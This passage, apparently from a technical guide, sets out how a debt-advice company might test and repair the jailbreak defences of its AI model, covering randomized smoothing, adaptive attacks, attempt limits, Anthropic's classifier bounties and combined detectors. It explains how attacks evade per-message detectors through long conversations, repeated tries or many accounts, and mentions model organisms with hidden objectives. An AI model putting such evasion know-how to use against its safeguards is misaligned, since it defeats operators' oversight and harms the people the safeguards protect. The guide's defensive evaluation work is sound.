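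The European opinion doesn't define "insignificant" as a maximum TPR, and Kulynych and colleagues don't settle which error rates would satisfy data-protection law. The debt-advice company therefore can't take its 3% limit from a regulator. It can record why it chose the limit, which attacks it tried and what ε its training code was designed to guarantee, so that a regulator who disagrees with the limit can still check the attacks and the ε.

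## Measuring robustness and setting limits on attempts

The debt-advice company's assistant passes its robustness test if it gets no more than 38 of 500 altered questions wrong. The result depends heavily on how the company alters the questions. Suppose a program adds random spelling mistakes and the assistant gets 15 wrong, for an accuracy of 97%. A tester then rewords each question repeatedly, looking for a version the assistant gets wrong, and finds one for 120 questions. Accuracy under this attack is 76%, so the assistant fails.

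The first figure is a fair measure of how well the assistant will answer customers who type badly. The second is a better guide to what an attacker could do, but a more skilled tester might have broken another 100 questions. Certified robustness is the share of questions for which someone has proved that the assistant's answer is right and stays the same under every change up to a stated size. The true worst-case accuracy under such changes is between the certified figure and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

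### Randomized smoothing

The best-known way to get such a proof comes from image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, run the classifier on all of them and take the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer to a noisy copy with probability p, no change to the picture smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

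radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that scale.

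The formula works because altering the picture shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. When σ is 0.5, a change of size 1 is a shift of two standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the share of copies that get the original answer from 99% to Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, which is still a majority. A change of size 1.16 lowers the worst-case share to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

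The developer can't know p exactly, so they have to estimate it from a sample and use the lower confidence limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p is only 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8 × σ.

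A developer who wants a larger radius can increase σ, but more noise also hides more of the picture.

| σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify | Pictures classified correctly and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.95 | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.9 | 37% at radius 1 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.8 | 12% at radius 3 |

The developer should therefore decide what size of change matters before choosing σ. Setting σ to 1 when attackers can only make changes of size 0.5 would waste a lot of accuracy.

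Smoothing also shows that random changes are much easier to withstand than changes an attacker chooses. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels by a distance of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. Random noise mostly moves the picture in directions that have little effect on the classifier's output, while an attacker can search for the direction that has the most.

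Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it is right. A fraud detector that passed every request as harmless would have an unlimited radius. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the smoothed classifier may certify the wrong answer. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small by the measure used in the proof, and slightly rotating a picture can be a very large change when measured pixel by pixel. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted people, because an attacker can use them to work out where to search.

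### Why certificates fit text badly

Bell-curve noise can't be added to the words in a request. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead hides random words and takes a vote over many partly hidden versions of the request.

Suppose a request has 20 words and the model receives a random nine of them each time. If an attacker changes one word, 45% of the versions contain the changed word. If 99% of the versions originally led the model to refuse, at least 54% still do, so the majority answer is still a refusal. With ten words visible, the guaranteed share would fall to 49%, which is too low for a certificate. So a guarantee against even one changed word requires the model to handle requests with more than half of the words missing. Models do this badly unless developers train them for it, as Cheng and colleagues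 did. They report that their method cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. However, their printed condition for a certificate appears too lenient, because it doesn't ensure that the original answer keeps its majority.

The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a question can reverse it, and an attacker can change 20 words in a request and still ask for the same phishing email. In an example from *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a comment about an airline changes whether a model classifies the comment as positive. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends certificates from synonym swaps to reordered, inserted or deleted words, but a free paraphrase can combine so many of these edits that it falls outside any practical radius.

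Other certificates for language models have practical drawbacks or rely on doubtful assumptions. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method that erases parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each resulting version. Certifying against longer attacks means checking more versions, which takes longer and causes more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts could flag as many as 20% of harmless prompts if it checks 20 versions of each. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), an earlier method called SmoothLLM assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. In the paper's tests, attack success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero.

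### Defences that failed retesting

Without a practical certificate, the company has to rely on attack tests, and almost any defence looks good against a weak attack. Researchers working on image classifiers learned this over several years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Their developers had claimed that the defences would hold even against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on an effect that stopped standard attacks from finding pictures that fool the classifier. Those pictures still existed, and attacks designed with this effect in mind could find them.

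After that, researchers came to expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. But developers who try to break their own defence may not try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also got past recent language-model defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations.

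Automated attacks are still useful as a minimum test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as safe only if it survives all of them. Averaging the results would hide weaknesses. If one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures and another fools it on a different 40, average accuracy is 60%, but the classifier withstands both attacks on just 20 pictures. The debt-advice company can score its 500 questions the same way. A bad result would be enough to reject the assistant, but even after a good one, the company should give someone who knows how the detector works a few days to try to defeat it.

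### Success as a curve

Testers can measure an attacker's effort in computation as well as in hours and money. *Risk Under Pressure* plots the share of requests on which an attack succeeds against the number of arithmetic operations the attack needs. This distinguishes a model that fails on the first try from one that fails only on the tenth. Running a model once takes a number of operations roughly equal to 2 × its number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words), so a 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion operations.

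The next table compares three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, under a compute-intensive attack that needs the model's weights and a low-compute attack that uses ready-made templates.

| Parameters | Expensive attack: trillion operations to break half the requests | Expensive attack: success within 10 tries | Cheap attack: trillion operations to break half the requests | Cheap attack: success within 10 tries |
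|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The largest model took 20 times as much computing to break as the smallest under the more compute-intensive attack, but only 2.8 times as much under the lighter one. A developer who tested only the more intensive attack would be far too optimistic about the largest model's robustness, since real attackers can use the lighter one. Much of the 20-fold increase also comes from the larger model needing 14 times as much computing to run. The absolute figures need some caution because, by the paper's formula, the model that judged the answers would alone use about 32 trillion operations per answer, more than some of the totals in the table.

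The attack-success curves of two models can cross, so which model is safer may depend on how much effort the attacker makes. *Risk Under Pressure* compares a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had extra safety training. Against an attack that uses a second model to rewrite the request, the original model was safer at low effort, but the safety-trained version was safer at high effort. After ten tries, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to the original model and 75% of requests to the safety-trained version. Against a more compute-intensive attack, the extra training raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Breaking the safety-trained version also took about five times as much computing for some kinds of harm as for others.

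These tests stop at ten tries, cover models with at most 8 billion parameters and include no adaptive attacks, so the figures don't apply to the strongest commercial models. A developer can still use the method to plot its own curves.

### Setting an attempt limit

Visitors to the company's website don't pay for its computing, so the number of tries is a more useful measure of effort there. It is also something the company can limit. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, then

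chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds. To keep that chance below 5%, the number of tries has to be less than ln 0.95 / ln 0.999 = 51.3, so the company can allow 51 tries.

But the company would first need good evidence that p is as low as 0.1%. If its red team fails in all 200 attempts, p could still be as high as 1.5%, which would justify a limit of only three tries. The company's existing 5% limit on successful attempts offers little protection against attackers who keep trying. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 2% would probably pass, and an attacker with 20 tries would beat it about a third of the time.

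The formula also assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of being answered on each try. The table shows what happens when that chance varies between requests but still averages 0.1%.

| Chance of success per try | All requests, 51 tries | All requests, 1,000 tries | Weak requests, 51 tries | Weak requests, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every request | 5.0% | 63% | – | – |
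| 0.2% for half, zero for the rest | 4.9% | 43% | 9.7% | 86% |
| 10% for one in 100, zero for the rest | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

In the second case, 1,000 tries succeed for an average of 43% of requests rather than 63%, but for 86% of the weak half. Keeping the weak half below 5% requires a limit of 25 tries instead of 51. In the third case, the average stays below 5% with no limit, although an attacker who picks a weak request is almost certain to succeed within 51 tries.

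The limit on attempts should therefore depend on whether attackers can choose between requests that serve the same purpose. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular question may have only a hard request to try, but one who wants a phishing email can ask for one that imitates a bank, an employer or a delivery company, and use whichever the assistant writes. When attackers have that choice, the company should base the limit on the requests most likely to succeed.

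Real models have this kind of variation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance usually shrinks much more slowly, because a few very hard requests take many tries to break. The open model Llama 3 8B was an exception because it had no such hard requests, and attackers succeeded on every request within the number of tries allowed.

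Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the effect of a large number of tries from a smaller test. They fit a curve to the spread of success rates across requests. One number from that curve, α, determines how quickly the remaining requests fall:

share broken in N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken in n tries) × (n / N)^α

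If 60% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 80% should break within 1,000. In tests with three attacks on two models, predictions from 100 tries per request were off from the true result at 1,000 tries by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points because it assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, so a request that didn't break in 100 tries is predicted never to break. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of tries, so the company can use it to see that a high limit is dangerous, but shouldn't use it to set a low one.

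For a strict limit, the company can give its red team the same number of tries per request that it plans to give visitors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of requests break within 25 tries, the team needs to make 25 tries at each of 59 representative requests, 1,475 in total, without a success. It should draw the 59 from the kinds of request that looked weakest in earlier tests. It also needs to choose its attack with the limit in mind. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on a single try, but more successful by the 15th.

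### Multiple accounts and ordinary users

An attacker with ten accounts gets ten times as many tries. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each account allows 51 tries, the attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to allow each account only five tries, or make it harder to open ten accounts. Tries also add up if the limit resets. At 51 tries a day, an attacker with one account gets 1,530 tries in a 30-day month and has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

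Attackers can also send many requests at once, as Feng and colleagues point out. A system that counts requests overnight would detect the attack only after it had finished, so the company needs to update the count before it answers each request. The company can't count attempts that attackers practise on other models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, an attack prepared on one open model and then used on another succeeded on 15% of requests within ten tries. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, which suggests that a limit on attempts would do little to stop attacks that transfer.

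Ordinary users bear much of the burden of a strict limit. A customer who sends the assistant 20 messages a day while sorting out their debts would use up 51 tries on the third day. The company could instead count only the requests its detector flags. At its original threshold, the detector flags 75% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If the company suspends an account at the fifth flag, an attacker gets fewer than two harmful requests past the detector on average. An honest visitor who sends 20 messages has about a one-in-a-million chance of suspension.

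This rule also becomes unfair over a longer period. The customer with 20 messages a day sends 600 in a month and has about a 72% chance of reaching five flags. The company could let flags expire after a few days, but an attacker could then wait and start again. False alarms also tend to fall on the same people. Someone who fell into debt because of a scam may need to describe the fraudulent emails in detail, and the detector could flag most of what they write. When a signed-in customer reaches five flags, the company would do better to have an adviser read the conversation before suspending the account.

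## Correcting controls after a failed test and checking the side effects

Suppose nine of the red team's 200 attempts get the debt-advice assistant to help with fraud. The company's rule allows four, so the assistant stays off the public website. The rule also calls for lowering the detector's threshold. But the company wrote it before anyone knew how the assistant would fail, so staff should first check whether a lower threshold would have stopped the nine attempts.

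### From a failure to a repair

The staff begin by replaying each successful attempt against the same version of the assistant, with every control switched on. They need to replay each attempt many times because a model's answers vary. An attempt that fails in all 20 replays could still have a success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Replaying also helps show which part of the system failed. When Anthropic invited people to attack an early version of its classifiers, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the result to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed that error, because the classifier had worked.

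The next step is to find out what the failures have in common. Suppose seven of the nine successful attacks came late in long conversations, and the detector, which reads one message at a time, scored all seven below 0.3. The other two scored 0.72 and 0.77. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 would stop only those two. The system would still fail the test because of the other seven, and the company would flag 5% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

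Lowering the detector's threshold is the right fix when the missed attacks score just below it. If they score far below it, the detector needs retraining on similar examples, provided that its input contains enough information to identify them. Retraining won't help a detector that checks one message at a time to recognise a fraud spread over ten, so the company needs one that checks whole conversations, as a replacement or an extra layer.

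Restricting access is faster than any of the other repairs except changing the threshold. The company could end anonymous conversations after ten messages until the new detector is ready. If the product is already public, a restriction may be the only repair available in time. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case gives itself a month to make one.

After the repair, the red team makes 200 new attempts that the engineers haven't seen. These should cover more than long conversations, because a repair can leave other weaknesses untouched. For example, the update from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 didn't fix weaknesses outside biology.

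### Deciding what to repair first

Counting successful jailbreaks gives a crude phishing email the same weight as a working cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity. The framework covers only attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes four scales, each from 0 to 3.

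| Scale | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | As capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

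The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how low or high that rating can go. A jailbreak that offers nothing new therefore can't rate highly just because it is easy to use. Developers should still handle a problem that scores zero, using ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

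In this account, the two ends of the capability scale use different baselines. A 3 means the model is as capable as it would be without safeguards, while a 0 means it is no better than existing tools. A weak model that loses all its safeguards could fit both scores. The Forum's emphasis on gains over existing tools suggests that 0 is the intended one. The debt-advice assistant's phishing emails would probably also get a 0 if they were within the framework's scope.

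Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, so a developer can get some evidence of how much capability an attacker gains by running an ordinary benchmark under the attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 this way. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score 25% because the questions have four options, so an attacker who has to use the second method gets a much less capable assistant.

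Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July, after an incident that made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. In Anthropic's draft, the summed score sets the minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or is more dangerous when combined with another open weakness, but they can't lower it.

Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but the same behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects it. Ratings can also rise. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once somebody publishes it. The developer should rate a jailbreak again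 when it becomes public.

Outside researchers writing in AI Frontiers complain that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared severity scale could reduce the disputes, but a developer would have to attach a deadline to each level to address the other two complaints. The debt-advice company might commit to taking the assistant offline the same day for a critical failure and to fixing a low-severity one by the next release.

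### How a test score improves without better protection

The company's engineers could add the nine successful attempts to the detector's training examples and rerun the same 200 attempts. The detector would probably recognise all nine, and the attack success rate would fall from 4.5% to zero. But a visitor who worded an attempt differently might still succeed as often as before.

Reusing a test can inflate the score even if nobody trains on it. If engineers try 20 versions of the assistant on the same 200 attempts, and every version has a true attack success rate of 5%, the results will still differ by luck. If they vary independently, the best version will show a success rate of about 2.4% on average, but its expected rate on new attempts is still 5%. The effect is smaller when the versions are similar, because they tend to fail on the same attempts. It is also smaller when the test is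 larger. With 2,000 attempts, the best of 20 versions would show about 4.1%.

This matters more when the developer makes more choices by looking at the test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set the weights for each pair of detectors by minimising attack success on the test set itself. This probably distorted the result very little, because each pair had only one number to adjust and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. The roughly 7,000 test exchanges also came from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. The debt-advice company could likewise keep one tester's attempts away from the engineers. That is a harder test than withholding a random share of everybody's attempts, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

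Public benchmarks have the same weakness once developers start tuning on them. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, has over 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. A developer could use the public prompts for repairs and have an outsider test the model on the private ones. A much better result on the public prompts than on the private ones would suggest that the repairs don't generalise. The benchmark also pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one, so a developer can check whether a repair only made the model refuse more often.

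Once the engineers have studied the failures, the withheld attempts are no longer an unseen test. The company can reuse them to check that old faults haven't returned, but it needs new attempts to decide whether the assistant passes.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers went through several rounds of this process. They are detectors trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

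Anthropic's first version was too strict. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's. But this version refused far more requests than later ones and needed a lot of computing power, so it wasn't practical to deploy.

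Anthropic then wrote a new list of topics and trained detectors based on a smaller model. *Constitutional Classifiers* says the permitted topics were essential to limiting wrongful refusals. Business Standard reports that in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 4.4%, against 86% without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. These figures are much better than the early version's, but the new detectors covered only chemical weapons, so the narrower scope may explain part of the drop in refusals from the early version. The new attack success rate also came from automated tests rather than thousands of hours of human effort.

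People soon did better than the automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight questions. By Anthropic's account, participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four of them got through all eight levels. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on everything, which the low average success rate of the automated attacks had not ruled out.

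Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that the 2025 design handled badly, partly because it evaluated answers separately from the requests. This was a fault in the design, so Anthropic changed the detectors' input instead of blocking individual attacks. The table compares the old design, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison, with three successors. An attack is high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

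| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One detector that reads requests and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small detector that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, January 2026 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

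The clearest improvement is the saving in computing. Anthropic's headline figure of 40-fold is relative to the system in the table that uses the most computing, but the saving over the 2025 design is still about 29-fold. If the rebuilt design uses about as much computing as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the computing required.

Most of the drop in refusals seems to have come from something other than the new design, such as better training, a different threshold or different traffic. The 2025 paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38%, and the final system's rate is 0.05%, but the rebuilt 2025 design's rate is only 0.073%.

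The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions. But if the system were as easy to break as the one in the third row, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one high-risk attack about 48% of the time. At the 2025 design's rate, the chance is about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the third system either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

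### When controls interact

The final system combines a separate language model with a probe, a detector that reads the guarded model's internal signals and uses very little compute. Combining detectors helps only if they miss different attacks.

Suppose a system blocks a request if either of two filters flags it, and each filter misses a share m of attacks. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

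where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10% and the misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. If the same attacks defeat both filters, the pair still misses 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, it misses 5.5%. Their false alarms nearly add up if they are independent, so two filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests flag almost 2% together.

Adding a second filter can make protection worse if the company keeps the combined false-positive rate fixed. The current filter catches 75% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. To add another like it, the company would have to raise both thresholds until each filter flags about 0.5% of harmless requests. Suppose each then catches 65% of harmful requests. Together they would catch 88% if their misses were independent, but only 65% if they missed the same requests. The company should run both filters on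 the same harmful requests and count how many both miss, rather than multiply the two miss rates.

Anthropic's researchers compared how their detectors ranked jailbreak attempts. The probe and the separate language model agreed less than two separate language models did, and combining the probe with the language model let fewer attacks through. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other detectors. The overall refusal rate did not show this side effect because the researchers had set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot traffic.

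In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the system decides those cases on a weighted average of the two scores rather than blocking whatever either detector flags. This saves computing and prevents many false alarms, but any attack that the probe scores too low never reaches the language model. A rule that both detectors must flag a request would have the same weakness. Under that rule, if each detector independently missed 10% of attacks, the pair would miss 19%.

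Changing one control can also make another control's settings wrong. If the debt-advice company suspends accounts at the fifth flag, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 raises an honest visitor's chance of suspension within 20 messages from about one in a million to about one in 390. It also cuts the number of harmful requests an attacker gets past the detector before suspension from about 1.7 to about 0.6. If the company wants the extra protection of the lower threshold, it should also raise the number of flags that triggers suspension, so that fewer honest visitors are suspended.

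### Privacy and robustness

The company might respond to a failed robustness test with adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to fool it. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences that work during training on image classifiers. It found that the advantage of membership inference (TPR minus FPR) was up to 4.5 times as large against defended models as against undefended ones. An advantage of 10 percentage points could therefore rise to 45.

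A likely reason is that robust training makes the model fit a small region around each training record instead of a single point. If the model is more stable around its training records than around new ones, an attacker has more evidence about which records were used in training. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, found that this doesn't always happen. In some settings the standard model overfits more than the robust one, and the amount of training data affects which is worse. Robust training therefore doesn't have to weaken privacy, but the company can't assume that privacy will be unaffected.

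Adding nine reworded copies of each customer's form to the training data would raise the differential privacy limit from ε to as much as 10ε, because the copies would count like duplicates. The company can prevent this by averaging the gradients of all ten versions before clipping, so that they count as one record. Training on invented questions that contain no customer data would be simpler.

Privacy noise also reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) shows that groups with few examples in the training data lost the most. Clipping and noise limit what a model can learn from any single record, and a rare case may have only one. At the debt-advice company, the lighthouse keeper gains the most privacy from the noise but may also get the worst advice, which the average score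 on 500 questions could hide.

The effect of noise on robustness is less predictable. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) found that networks trained with differential privacy were in some settings easier to fool than ordinary ones. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu, 2022) found that private models can sometimes be more robust, depending on the training settings and whether the model first learned from public data. The company starts from a general-purpose model, which may help, but it still has to repeat the robustness test each time it changes the noise.

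Repairing the detector can also create a privacy problem. If the company trains it on real customers' conversations, the detector becomes a second model that could reveal who was in its training data, so it needs its own membership test.

### Which tests to repeat

The table lists changes the debt-advice company might make and uses the limits the company set before testing. Reversing a change restores a version that already failed, so the assistant stays off the public website until another repair passes.

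| Change | Tests to rerun | Result that would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the detector's threshold to 0.6 | 200 new fraud attempts; false alarms on recent traffic; wrongful suspensions | More than four attempts succeed, or the detector flags more than 5% of harmless requests |
| Replace the detector with one that reads whole conversations | 200 new attempts in short and long conversations; harmless conversations about scams; a membership test if it trained on customers' conversations | More than four attempts succeed, or it catches fewer single-message attacks than the old detector at the same false-positive rate |
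| Add a second filter | Both filters together, on the same attacks and the same harmless requests | The pair misses at least as many attacks as the old filter did at the same total false-positive rate |
| End anonymous conversations after ten messages | 200 new attempts within the limit; a count of honest visitors cut off | More than four attempts succeed, or testers can get round the limit by starting a new conversation |
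| Retrain with more privacy noise | All three original tests; questions from customers with unusual circumstances; the detector's threshold if it reads the model's internal signals | More than 38 of 500 altered questions get wrong answers, or more than four fraud attempts succeed |
| Train on reworded questions | 500 newly altered questions; the membership test; 200 new fraud attempts | The membership attack flags more than 20 of 1,000 training records, or either of the other tests fails |

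## How much confidence passed tests justify

After the repairs, the red team makes 200 new attempts on the debt-advice assistant and none succeeds. The company may now launch, but this pass is weaker evidence than a failure would have been, because one successful attack proves that the assistant has a weakness, once staff have replayed it and read the answer, while a failed attack proves only that this attempt didn't work on this occasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when a red team has limited access or resources.

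How much a clean result should reassure the company depends on the red team's detection power, which is the chance that it would find a weakness if there were one. Suppose staff think it 50% likely that the assistant has a cheap weakness, one that an ordinary visitor could find within a day. If π is that probability and d is the detection power, then after a test that finds nothing

probability of a weakness = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

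With a starting estimate of 50%, a clean result from a team with 80% detection power lowers the probability of an easily exploited weakness to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. With 30% power, the probability falls only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 95% power. The probability after testing also depends on the starting estimate. If staff think a new and untried detector is 90% likely to have such a weakness, a clean result from a team with 80% power still leaves the probability at 64%.

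### Estimating detection power

The company can estimate its red team's power by planting faults. Engineers put ten in a private copy of the assistant, such as a detector that ignores one topic, without telling the testers what or how many they are. If the testers find eight, the estimated power is 80%. With only ten faults, though, the 95% confidence interval for the power runs from 44% to 97%, so the 17% above could be from about 2% to 36%. If the testers found 40 of 50 faults, the range would be about 9% to 25%.

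AI safety researchers already build models with deliberate faults, called model organisms. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), these have included models with hidden objectives and models whose deceptive behaviour persists through safety training. A developer could give such a model to its testers to see whether they find the fault.

Planted faults probably make a team look better than it is, because engineers plant the faults they can think of, and testers are likely to think of the same ones. The company could instead give new testers an old version of the assistant, without telling them about the faults it later found. If they don't find that the old detector missed frauds spread over long conversations, the company has reason to suspect that they are missing faults in the current version too.

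Another way to estimate power is to have two teams test the same version separately and compare what they find. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 30 in total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about five undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, since seven shared weaknesses instead of ten would raise the estimated total to 43. The teams also need to agree on what counts as one weakness. A practical rule is to count two attacks as the same weakness if one fix stops both.

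The estimate is too low if both teams search the same places. Suppose there are 20 easy weaknesses and 40 hard ones. The first team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 60% and 7.5%. On average they would find 20 and 15 weaknesses, with about ten in common, as before. The estimate would still be 30, but the true total is 60, so 35 weaknesses remain undiscovered rather than the five that the estimate implies.

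This is likely to happen in practice. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way to assign red-team work, notes that testers with open-ended instructions tend to focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Choosing teams with different backgrounds would help, but assigning each team its own topics would cause the opposite error by making the overlap artificially small and the estimated total too high.

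### Attackers who choose their inputs

With no successes in 200 independent attempts, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such attempts succeed. This bound applies only to attempts sampled the way the testers sampled theirs, and an attacker doesn't have to sample at random.

Suppose one in every 100,000 possible requests gets past every control. A tester who samples 3,000 requests at random has a 97% chance of seeing none succeed, and can then correctly report that the success rate is below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds a request that works can use it repeatedly or publish it. The risk from this attacker depends on how long they take to find such a request. That time depends on how they search, and a random sample doesn't measure it.

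Random sampling is appropriate when nobody is trying to cause the failure. If the company draws 500 questions at random from last month's conversations and the assistant answers 490 correctly, that result is a good basis for estimating how often the assistant will mislead ordinary customers next month. The company shouldn't use the same reasoning for fraud attempts.

### From test scale to deployment scale

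Rare failures can also appear after launch because there are many more requests than in testing, even if nobody searches for them cleverly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to predict such failures from a much smaller test. It estimates the effect of more requests, unlike Feng and colleagues' formula, which covers more tries at the same requests.

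The method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. A request that gets a refusal in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which the paper calls its elicitation probability, p. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Collect test requests of the same type as the real ones.
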